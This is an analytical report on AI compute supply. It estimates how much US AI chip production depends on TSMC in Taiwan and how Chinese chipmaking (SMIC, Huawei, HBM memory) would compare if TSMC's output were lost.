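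The size of the US lead in 2027 depends mostly on American policy. Rhodium Group estimates that strict controls would double the ratio of US to Chinese AI compute from 6 to 12. The ratio can rise this quickly because ending a rental contract removes computing power from the Chinese total at once, whereas building fabs takes years. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American chips in overseas data centres.

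By 2030, Chinese chip production affects the US lead about as much as American policy does. A ratio of 17 means that Chinese firms have about 6% as much compute as the United States, a ratio of 5 means 20%, and a ratio of 3 means 33%. Under strict controls, fast rather than slow growth in Chinese chipmaking raises the Chinese figure from 6% to 20%, or 14 percentage points. Under looser controls, it adds 13 points. Loosening the controls also adds 13 or 14 points, whether Chinese production grows quickly or slowly. These numbers are rough because the original ratios are rounded.

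Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies. The baseline US-to-China compute ratio for 2030 could therefore be anywhere from 3 to 17. If the ratio were 5 after the loss of TSMC, China would have gained substantially against a baseline of 17 but lost ground against a baseline of 3.

### Smuggling, rentals and software

Smuggling is a large source of uncertainty in the ratio because it adds to China's stock, which is the smaller of the two. Epoch AI's estimates of smuggled compute run from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e by the end of 2025. With the low figure in the sum for China above, the location-based ratio for that date is about 9, and with the high figure it is about 5. Even the high figure may be too low. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that the chip research firm SemiAnalysis has data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts'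 worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At the world average of about 1.5 million H100e per gigawatt, that would be over 2 million H100e, although this figure is more recent than Epoch AI's.

Rented compute is even harder to estimate. It makes up over a third of ChinaTalk's total, and none of the four big American cloud companies would say what share of their capacity serves Chinese firms.

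Chinese chips may also perform worse than their specifications suggest. ChinaTalk calls the quality of Huawei's hardware and software an open question. Domestic chips make up about half of the compute that ChinaTalk counts inside China. If they delivered, say, a 30% smaller share of their rated performance than American chips do, the effective Chinese stock would shrink by 15%, and a US lead of 7 to 1 would become a little over 8 to 1.

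The H100e measure can also understate what China has. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which count for only 224,000 H100e because their raw computing power is low. But the H20 has very fast memory and, according to ChinaTalk, is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models. If each H20 counted as one H100, China's total would rise by almost 1.3 million H100e, and the location-based ratio at the end of 2025 would fall from between 7 and 8 to between 4 and 5. But this adjustment would overstate China's position, because the measure also understates the newest chips in American data centres.

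## How far US AI chips depend on Taiwan

TSMC makes all the major American AI chips, nearly all of them in Taiwan. The main exception is its Arizona plant, which began ramping up production of Nvidia processors in late 2025. In July 2026, TSMC was still sending those processors to Taiwan for packaging.

### The main chip families

| Chip family | TSMC node | Where TSMC makes the dies | Where the packaging happens |
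|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | N4 | Taiwan, some in Arizona | Taiwan |
| Nvidia Rubin | 3nm | Taiwan | Taiwan |
| Google TPUv7 | 3nm, by analysts' accounts | Taiwan | Taiwan |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 3nm | Taiwan | Taiwan |
| AMD Instinct MI400 series | 2nm and 3nm | Taiwan | Taiwan |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | 3nm, by early press reports | Taiwan | Taiwan |

A die's process node largely determines where it can be made. TSMC's only working 3nm and 2nm fabs are in Taiwan. According to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on TSMC's October call with investors, the company's 3nm fab in Arizona should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027 and the one in Japan in 2028. Arizona can make Blackwell dies today because Blackwell uses the older N4 process. As American companies move to Rubin and other 3nm chips, the share of their designs that Arizona can make will fall until the new fab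 opens.

Server assembly is less tied to Taiwan, but its supply chain still depends on Taiwanese companies. CFR's Sherry Hsiao notes that Nvidia's Rubin platform relies on 150 partners in Taiwan. AMD's Helios, a rack-sized system built around its newest chips, uses two Taiwanese packaging companies, Advanced Semiconductor Engineering and Siliconware, and three Taiwanese server makers, Wiwynn, Wistron and Inventec. The server makers' plants abroad could keep operating for a while.

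Circuit boards, power supplies and cooling parts are more of a worry, since one missing part can hold up a whole rack. But if TSMC stopped production, there would be far fewer processors to put into racks, so suppliers outside Taiwan that now meet a small part of demand for the other parts might then meet most of it. Assembly is therefore unlikely to be the tightest limit.

### Several designers, one foundry

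The growing number of American chip designers gives cloud companies some protection. If a new Nvidia chip had a serious flaw, they could buy more AMD chips or use more of their own. Shipments of Google's in-house chips have grown especially fast. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter.

Having several chip designers doesn't protect supply if they all depend on one foundry and it stops production. Suppose five designers each used a different foundry, and each foundry had an independent 10% chance of stopping in a given year. All five designers would lose production in the same year about once every 100,000 years. If they shared a single foundry with the same 10% chance, they would all lose production about once every ten years.

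The designers also compete for the same capacity. Nvidia holds about 60% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, according to *TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race* (Hart, 2026), which doesn't show where the figure comes from. In the interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel discusses how Nvidia secured its share of TSMC's output early while Google was left short. OpenAI designed its own chip, Jalapeño, with Broadcom and had TSMC make it. Even Intel, which has its own fabs, used TSMC for its Gaudi 3 accelerator.

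### What TSMC makes in Arizona

TSMC's first fab in Phoenix has been making N4 chips in high volume since late 2024. Marquez (2025), in *TSMC Arizona now produces Nvidia's next-gen Blackwell chips for AI, supercomputers*, reported that the fab was ramping up production of Blackwell wafers in October 2025. By July 2026, it had produced the first dies for the GB300, which uses the upgraded Blackwell Ultra, according to Saleem (2026), in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*. AMD has also validated server processors there, but they are general-purpose CPUs, not AI accelerators.

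The fab's output is harder to establish. On its Arizona web page, TSMC promises "tens of thousands" of wafers a month from the whole campus but gives no figure for current output. When it announced the first fab in 2020, it planned to make 20,000 wafers a month there.

Apple's orders offer a rough check. The fab is making more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026, for products including iPhones, iPads and watches, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer is approximately:

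dies per wafer = πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter, 300 mm, and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. A phone processor measures around 100 mm² and a watch chip much less. If Apple's chips average between 50 and 100 mm² and 90% of them work, making 100 million working chips a year would take about 7,000 to 14,500 wafers a month. That is consistent with a fab of roughly the planned size, with Apple using about a third to three quarters of its capacity.

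By the same formula, the fab could make the dies for about 12 million H100e a year if it dropped all its other customers and ran at 20,000 wafers a month. A Blackwell chip contains two dies of about 800 mm² each, and about 65 such dies fit on a wafer. At a 70% yield, each wafer provides enough working dies for 22 or 23 chips. Each chip counts as about 2.3 H100e, so a wafer provides roughly 50 H100e.

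One Arizona fab could supply dies for 16% to 22% of the computing power that the United States would otherwise add in 2027. If the US stock, roughly 23 to 32 million H100e in mid-2026, keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will add about 55 to 75 million in 2027. Patel's figures point to the upper end. In the interview, Patel expected about 20 gigawatts of new American data-centre capacity in 2026, or some 30 million H100e at the current world average of power per H100e, and 2.5 times that is 75 million.

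This is an upper bound. A wafer takes months to pass through a fab, so the first extra Blackwell dies would arrive well into the year. Apple would also have to give up its chips, which would probably take a government order or a very high price. If Apple kept its share, the remaining wafers would cover only about 4% to 14% of expected American supply, even if every other customer gave up theirs. The Arizona fab also relies on Taiwan for experienced engineers and many of its suppliers.

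### Packaging still happens in Taiwan

A Blackwell die can't be used until it is joined to a second Blackwell die and to memory. In July 2026, every Blackwell die made in Arizona still went to Taiwan for this step, according to *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026).

TSMC's packaging plant in Phoenix was in the initial stages of construction in April, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). TSMC's December statement doesn't give a date for the plant's first output or specify which chips it will handle.

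Amkor, an American company that packages and tests chips for others, may get there sooner. It is building its own campus in Arizona and planned, as of late 2025, to start production in early 2028. Three deals in 2026 suggest that customers are serious about using it:

- TSMC and Amkor signed a ten-year agreement to expand packaging in Arizona, according to Chen (2026), in *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*.
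- Nvidia committed a $1.5 billion prepayment for packaging and testing capacity, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*, reported in July.
- In September, Amkor raised its planned investment to about $12 billion because customers' commitments had already outgrown the 33,000 square metres of cleanroom in the first phase. The second phase should add 60,000.

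But none of this would package a Blackwell chip in early 2027. The nearest alternatives would be Amkor's existing plants in South Korea, Samsung's packaging lines and Intel's plant in New Mexico. They use somewhat different methods, and Nvidia would have to test and approve its chips at each site.

Package size is another obstacle. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in October that the company was mass-producing packages five times as large as the biggest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. He said he didn't think any other company could do this, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. Blackwell's package is smaller, so rivals may have a better chance of making it than the largest new designs.

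CoWoS packaging mounts a chip's dies on an interposer, a thin layer that carries the wiring between them. About 15 Blackwell-sized interposers fit on a wafer. Packaging everything the Arizona fab could make would take about 30,000 interposer wafers a month, nearly a quarter of TSMC's own target of 125,000. If the loss of TSMC included its packaging plants in Taiwan, a large share of Arizona's AI dies would probably end up in storage.

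### Whether reshoring has solved the problem

TSMC's planned investment in Arizona has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion. President Trump put it at $365 billion at a ceremony on December 4, but the company told Reuters that the total hadn't changed. Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term in 2029, according to CFR.

The published schedule is a lot slower than the headline number suggests.

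| TSMC plant in Arizona | Process | Status in late 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | N4 | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3nm | TSMC is installing equipment | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2nm and A16, its successor | Equipment due from September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | 2nm and A16 | Early construction | No firm date |
| Fifth fab | Not specified | Groundbreaking on December 4 | No date |
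| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction | No date |

*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives the date for the third fab's equipment. At the second fab, TSMC finished the building in 2025, and the remaining stages before volume production will take roughly two years.

Even the number of plants is unsettled. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) counts 12 fabs and packaging plants, while EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) gives a range of six to more than ten fabs, plus packaging. When an analyst asked for a timetable on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said it would depend on the market.

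The $265 billion total for Arizona is more than four times TSMC's worldwide capital budget for 2026, which is $60 billion to $64 billion. The budget will probably rise, and TSMC has already spent part of the Arizona total. Still, to finish by 2029 it would have to direct a very large share of its spending to Arizona, and it isn't doing that. Over the next several years it plans 13 leading-edge fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and another five or six abroad, so at most about a third of the new plants will be outside Taiwan. It is also turning Chiayi, in southern Taiwan, into one of the world's largest packaging bases (Qin and Yang, 2026, *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*).

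It is unclear which chips Trump's target of half covers, or whether it refers to wafers, revenue or factories. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona* puts Arizona's share of TSMC's most advanced capacity, at 2nm and below, at around 30% once all the announced fabs are complete. Intel's American fabs could raise the US share of leading-edge wafers, but they don't make the AI chips in question.

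Hsiao doubts that the new plants will matter before the AI race reaches a decisive stage, citing shortages of labor and water in Arizona. Whether they will depends on when that stage comes, which nobody knows. The plants would do little to offset a loss of TSMC's production in 2027, but they should help considerably more from 2028, when Arizona should have a working 3nm fab and Amkor should be able to package some of its dies nearby.

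TSMC will still introduce new processes in Taiwan first. It plans to start volume production of A14, the generation after 2nm, in 2028. It has promised to make A14 in Arizona too, but has not given a date. TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, says that developing such a process, building the capacity and ramping up production takes five to seven years.

### What Samsung and Intel could add

Samsung and Intel nominally have plenty of advanced capacity, and Intel makes its 2nm-class PC processor in Arizona. But neither could start making Nvidia's Blackwell from the existing design files, because a chip's layout follows the rules of one foundry's process. Nvidia would have to redo much of the physical design, order new masks (the plates that carry the circuit patterns) and test the result. This usually takes years. An emergency might shorten that, but probably not enough to matter in the first twelve months.

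Samsung already makes a few AI chips. It has made the processors in Tesla's cars, and in July 2025 it signed a $16.5 billion contract to make a later Tesla AI chip at its new plant in Taylor, Texas. Groq, which designs chips for running trained models, chose Samsung's 4nm process in 2023, and Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025. Groq's design is unusually well suited to a crisis because it keeps data in memory on the processor, so it needs no HBM. But chips like these can't easily replace Blackwell for training large models, and they make up a small part of American supply.

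Intel has less to offer in AI accelerators for now, although its New Mexico packaging plant might be more useful in the first year than its fabs.

TSMC may also run more fabs in the United States. In October, Wei said the company was evaluating sites in Texas and discussing capacity with Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, on condition that TSMC operate any shared plant. Neither project would produce chips in time to help if TSMC's production were lost in the next year.

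### Memory from South Korea

If South Korea were unaffected, HBM would be in surplus at first, because SK Hynix and Samsung would keep making it for American chips that TSMC could no longer package.

Rubin would be a partial exception because it uses HBM4, and SK Hynix has TSMC make the logic die at the base of its HBM4 stacks. Losing TSMC would therefore interrupt some HBM4 production too. Blackwell uses the previous generation, HBM3E, which doesn't have this problem, and that is another reason to expect the surviving production to be Blackwell.

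If a war closed South Korea's ports or spread to the country itself, memory would become the tightest limit on US chip production. Micron is American, but it makes part of its HBM in Taiwan and much of the rest of its advanced memory in Japan, which a war might also reach. Samsung's fabs and Amkor's packaging lines in South Korea would face the same danger as the memory plants. The United States would then lose most of its substitute packaging and could finish only as many new chips as its HBM stocks allowed.

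### How much supply would survive the first year

If TSMC's production and all advanced packaging in Taiwan stopped at the end of 2026, and South Korea was unaffected, the new supply of American AI chips in 2027 would depend mostly on how many Arizona-made dies other companies could package.

Amkor, Intel and Samsung don't publish comparable figures for their spare capacity. A plausible assumption is that they could package the equivalent of 2,000 to 10,000 CoWoS wafers a month, averaged over a year that would begin with months of testing. At 15 Blackwell chips per wafer and 2.3 H100e per chip, that comes to about 0.8 to 4 million H100e, or 1% to 8% of the 55 to 75 million that the United States would otherwise add. Samsung's own AI chips might raise the top of the range to 10%.

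Even the upper figure would require only about 7,000 Arizona wafers a month, a third of the first fab's planned capacity. The fab could probably supply that many without taking all of Apple's share. Packaging is therefore the limit in this case, and a few thousand more packaging wafers a month would do more for American AI than another fab.

The result depends on what causes the loss. An earthquake might wreck TSMC's fabs but spare some of the packaging plants, which are spread around the island.

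| What else stops, besides TSMC's fabs in Taiwan | New US supply in 2027, as a share of what was expected | Tightest step |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging in Taiwan | 1% to 10% | Packaging |
| Nothing | 5% to 25% | Wafers |
| Packaging in Taiwan and memory from South Korea | Close to zero | Memory |

The middle row assumes that the Arizona fab could keep sending dies to Taiwan, as it does now. The row's range depends mainly on how much of the fab's capacity Apple would give up.

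Unsold finished chips already outside Taiwan would add to these figures, but there is no sound estimate of how many there are. Sold chips awaiting installation are already counted in the installed stock. TSMC reported 82 days of inventory at the end of September 2026, but that figure covers all its products, including half-processed wafers, and much of the inventory would be stuck in Taiwan.

Supply is growing so quickly that a month of production at the end of 2026 equals about 5% of what the United States would add in 2027, rather than a twelfth. If sellers held one to two months of finished chips outside Taiwan, they could deliver another 5% to 10%. If Taiwan's packaging were lost but South Korea were unaffected, in the first year American buyers would then get roughly 6% to 20% of the computing power they had expected, including the inventory, which could be sold only once.

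## What China can produce without TSMC

Chinese fabs would keep making AI chips if TSMC's stopped, but they make few so far. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei is limited more by a shortage of memory than of processors. But its output would be much larger relative to the American supply in the first year after losing TSMC, when American companies could still get only a few chips.

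### How SMIC makes 7nm chips without EUV

SMIC prints its chips with DUV light, which has a wavelength of 193 nm, compared with 13.5 nm for EUV. The wavelength limits how fine a pattern a lithography machine can print in one exposure:

smallest pitch = 2k × wavelength ÷ NA

The pitch is the distance from one line to the next. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and is 1.35 in the best DUV machines. The factor k depends on the rest of the process and can't go much below 0.28. DUV therefore can't print a pitch below about 80 nm in a single exposure, but the finest wires in SMIC's newest chips have a pitch of 32.5 nm.

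SMIC makes finely spaced features by multiplying a coarser pattern. It prints lines, coats them with a thin film, and etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines. Removing the original lines leaves two thin walls in place of each one, which halves the spacing. Doing this twice reduces the spacing to a quarter of the original. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor and found transistor parts about 32 nm apart, which fits a 128 nm pattern divided by four (*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*).

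Each repetition adds coating and etching steps, and often extra masks to cut the lines where the circuit needs gaps. If a layer takes three exposures instead of one, a lithography machine can process only a third as many wafers for that layer. The patterns must also line up to within a few nanometres each time, which adds chances to ruin a die. TSMC's N6, an older process of about the same density, uses only double patterning for its finest wires.

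The Kirin 9030 uses N+3, SMIC's most advanced process in mass production. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes N+3 as a refined 7nm-class process that is still well short of the 5nm processes TSMC and Samsung sell.

| Process | Transistors per mm², in millions |
|---|---|
| TSMC N6 | 108 |
| SMIC N+3 | 113 |
| SMIC N+4 (estimate) | 138 |
| SMIC N+5 (estimate) | 164 |
| TSMC N3P, which Nvidia uses for Rubin | 224 |

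The figures for N+4 and N+5 are Ahmad and Wagner's projections of what SMIC could reach without EUV. N+4 would need quadruple patterning on more layers, and N+5 would probably require moving the power wiring to the back of the wafer. They consider each change plausible on its own but expect the difficulties to add up. TSMC is also improving its processes, and Epoch AI expects its best one to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

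### Yield and capacity

Large dies are especially hard for SMIC. If defects fall at random across a wafer, the yield drops exponentially with the area of the die:

yield = e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area. Epoch AI assumes, as an example, that 70% of the dies for a 137 mm² phone processor work, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At the same defect rate, a much smaller share of larger dies would work.

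| Die | Area | Yield at 0.26 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone processor | 137 mm² | 70% |
| Ascend 950 (two per chip) | about 400 mm² | 35% |
| Ascend 910C (two per chip) | about 665 mm² | 18% |
| A die the size of Blackwell's | 800 mm² | 12% |

Huawei seems to have designed around this. Its flagship for 2026, the 950, has smaller dies than the 910C, its best AI chip in 2025. The smaller dies would roughly double the yield.

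Published yield figures for Chinese chips are lower than TSMC's, but they vary. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* relays an estimate of 30% for the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware gives about 20% for Cambricon, another Chinese designer. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts SMIC's 7nm yields below 50% and TSMC's at 90%. Differences in die size could explain much of the spread, and SMIC has probably improved since.

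The capacity estimates differ even more. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, expected SMIC to be able to process 45,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this forecast conservative. But Japan's Nikkei newspaper, cited in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), put the whole country's output in February 2026 at fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably per month. The time new lines take to reach full output is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

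According to Nikkei's sources, China wants to reach 100,000 wafers within one to two years and to add another 500,000 by 2030. Some of this would come from Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* forecasts that Hua Hong will make only several thousand 7nm-class wafers a month by the end of 2026. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong because the government told it to. That would make China's supply less dependent on one company and weaken the effect of sanctions aimed only at SMIC.

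### Why memory runs out before processors

Even at the low estimate, SMIC's capacity would probably cover Huawei's needs. By the dies-per-wafer formula used above for Arizona, about 143 Ascend 950 dies fit on a wafer. At a 35% yield, about 50 of them work, enough for 25 chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. If SMIC made all the dies for those chips, including the larger ones for the 910C, it would need around 9,000 wafers a month, or 11,000 if a fifth of the chips failed in packaging.

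High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is much scarcer. Manufacturers make it by thinning memory dies, running thousands of tiny vertical connections through them and stacking eight or more. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has plenty of capacity for ordinary memory but was using only 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. Patel and colleagues estimated that its 2026 output would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. They thought Huawei could build over 5 million if it had memory for every processor SMIC could make. Tom's Hardware reports a similar total, assuming that Huawei's AI chips get half of SMIC's advanced output and that fewer than half the dies work.

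Beijing's requests in trade talks with Washington also support this conclusion. According to Patel and colleagues, Beijing asked for looser controls on HBM but not for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

There is also some evidence of a wafer shortage. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's 7nm capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC was using 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and raising prices. However, SMIC also makes phone processors, which Beijing could cut back in an emergency to free wafers for AI chips, while China has no similar reserve of HBM.

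Chinese companies did have a stockpile of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), having gathered 13 million stacks from all suppliers. Samsung shipped 7 million of those between December 2, 2024, when the United States announced controls on HBM, and the end of that month, when companies had to comply. Each Huawei 910C uses eight 16 GB stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

Most of China's stockpile of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has been used. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million, and that a fifth of chips fail in packaging. On those assumptions, Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million could supply another 280,000 910C chips, or 430,000 if HBM smuggled in during 2025 is included. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

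### Huawei's output by source of memory

Huawei has responded by splitting the Ascend 950 into two versions. The 950PR lacks true HBM and probably uses something close to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory found in phones. It suits prefill, the stage in which a model processes the user's input, because prefill involves a lot of arithmetic for each byte of data. Decoding, the stage in which the model generates the answer, requires reading the model's weights from memory over and over, so Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the second version, the 950DT.

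Epoch AI's model adds up the chips that could be made with each supply of memory in 2026. The last column is based on Epoch's ratings of about 0.5 H100e for a 950 and 0.76 for a 910C.

| Memory | Chip | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPDDR or similar, probably from CXMT | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
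| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The total is 1.5 million chips with the computing power of about 880,000 H100e (the rows add up to slightly less because of rounding). Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in the same year, with the computing power of 23 million H100e. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, and each has roughly a seventh of the computing power. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's total computing power is only 6% of Nvidia's.

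The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the model. Epoch AI inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and calls them highly speculative, but smuggled HBM is a fairly small part of the total. A larger concern is that over 40% of the computing power depends on foreign memory, most of which Huawei can use only once.

Huawei's software also limits what its chips can do. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips.

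### Forecasts to 2028 and 2030

Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei will depend on Chinese memory and whatever it can smuggle. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2028, up from 30,000 at the end of 2026. Epoch AI's median estimate is that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would grow from about 120,000 H100e in 2026 to just under 1 million in 2028. Nvidia would make nearly 100 million H100e that year.

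The gap in computing power is so wide because Huawei's two disadvantages multiply. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and it gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so the gap is nearly 200 to 1. By 2028, Nvidia should have only 11 times as much HBM but get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so the gap would still be about 100 to 1.

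This forecast assumes that TSMC keeps running. Nvidia's growing advantage per gigabyte comes from chips that TSMC makes on its newest processes in Taiwan. If those fabs stopped, most of the remaining American production would be Blackwell, and the performance Huawei has to match would stop rising.

Huawei could also exceed the 2028 forecast. The forecast leaves out chips like the 950PR that don't need HBM, although Huawei's roadmap includes no others. Smuggling HBM could also raise output, but even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much as its Chinese suppliers provided, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would make only about 11 million H100e in 2028. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

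Huawei looks somewhat stronger when measured by memory bandwidth. In 2028, its chips made with Chinese HBM would have the combined bandwidth of 2.8 million H100s, or 3.2% of Nvidia's total.

Huawei has also moved up its next chip, the 960DT, which should be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months early, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. But a better chip will add little unless there is enough HBM for it or it needs less memory for the same amount of computing.

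In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China processes 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM, which is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e. That is small compared with Nvidia's expected output in 2028, but not compared with what other chipmakers might produce without Taiwan. Dylan Patel guesses that Samsung and Intel might together supply chips for 10 to 20 gigawatts a year by the end of the decade in that case, or 15 to 30 million H100e at today's average of 1.5 million per gigawatt. Newer chips and TSMC's plants in Arizona would raise that number.

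### Other Chinese designers

Other Chinese companies besides Huawei also supply AI chips. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies will ship 2.12 million high-end AI chips in 2026, more than twice as many as in 2025. It puts Huawei's share of the domestic market at more than half. Chinese companies would have about 13% of the world market, which is far higher than Epoch AI's figure, but DIGITIMES counts chips rather than computing power. If the chips averaged about 0.6 H100e each, as Huawei's do, they would total around 1.25 million H100e.

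Cambricon, probably the most important Chinese AI chip designer after Huawei, planned to ship about 500,000 chips in 2026. TrendForce reports that TSMC made its earlier Siyuan 290, while its current flagship, the 590, seems to come from SMIC's N+2 process. Cambricon therefore competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers as well as CXMT's memory, and at a 20% yield it would use a lot of wafers.

It is harder to say who makes the latest chips from Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Hygon. Ahmad and Wagner name T-Head among the companies that could benefit as SMIC's processes spread to other fabs, but don't say which foundry it uses now. Any Chinese designer that still relied on TSMC would have to redesign its chips for SMIC or Hua Hong, so the loss of TSMC could cut China's output too.

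### Chinese output against what the United States would have left

If TSMC's production and all packaging in Taiwan stopped at the end of 2026, the United States could expect about 0.8 to 5.5 million H100e of newly made chips in 2027. Huawei's 880,000 H100e is roughly equal to the low end of that range and about a sixth of the high end.

That figure is for 2026, but it is also a reasonable guide to 2027. CXMT's expansion should provide three to four times as much HBM for Huawei's chips, enough for about 0.4 million H100e. If Huawei also made another 750,000 of the 950PR, that would add nearly 0.4 million H100e. Together, these would roughly replace what Huawei loses when the stockpile runs out.

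| What is lost | US supply in the first year, in millions of H100e | Huawei's output as a share of it | All Chinese output as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's fabs and packaging in Taiwan | 0.8 to 5.5 | 15% to 110% | 25% to 155% |
| The same, but counting finished chips held outside Taiwan | 3.5 to 13 | 7% to 25% | 10% to 35% |
| TSMC's fabs in Taiwan only | 3 to 14 | 6% to 30% | 9% to 40% |

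China would still add less computing power than the United States in most of these cases. It would add more only if very little American packaging capacity were available and sellers had few finished chips in stock. But the middle row is a poor guide to the second year, because the stock would be gone by then.

China's output would therefore be just large enough to matter, mostly because the American supply would be so small. If South Korean memory were lost as well, almost any Chinese production would exceed the American supply. But a war on that scale would hit China's chipmakers too.

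### Whether Chinese production would survive the conflict

All of China's 7nm and 14nm capacity runs on DUV machines from ASML, according to Patel. The Netherlands and Japan have stopped their companies from selling some equipment to China. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that these companies are still allowed to service machines already in Chinese fabs. SMIC needs this servicing to keep its yields up, and it also needs imported chemicals.

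The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would cut much of this off. It would ban sales to China of immersion DUV machines, the kind SMIC uses for its finest patterns, according to *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from the office of its sponsor, Rep. Baumgartner. It would also restrict servicing and technical support at every fab run by SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and the memory maker YMTC. The Next Web notes that existing capacity would then degrade over time.

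Washington's allies have resisted the MATCH Act. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales, and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, has called the bill "extremely unwise". The act was still a proposal in early December, according to the Chinese state media report *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026), although its supporters had planned to attach it to the annual defence bill.

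How much of this support China would lose depends on what stopped TSMC. After an earthquake, the Dutch and Japanese governments would have no new reason to cut off SMIC. SMIC's main problem might be competing for machines and parts with TSMC, which would need the same suppliers to rebuild. After an invasion or a blockade, those governments would probably agree quickly to restrictions they reject today.

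SMIC could likely keep producing chips for a while if foreign supplies were cut off. Chinese chipmakers have spent years stockpiling equipment, often rushing to order it after the US announced export controls but before the Netherlands or Japan matched them. Huawei has bought over $9 billion of tools, some for its own fabs and some for its toolmaking affiliate, SiCarrier, to copy. Photoresist would be a more urgent problem than equipment because it comes largely from Japan and deteriorates in storage.

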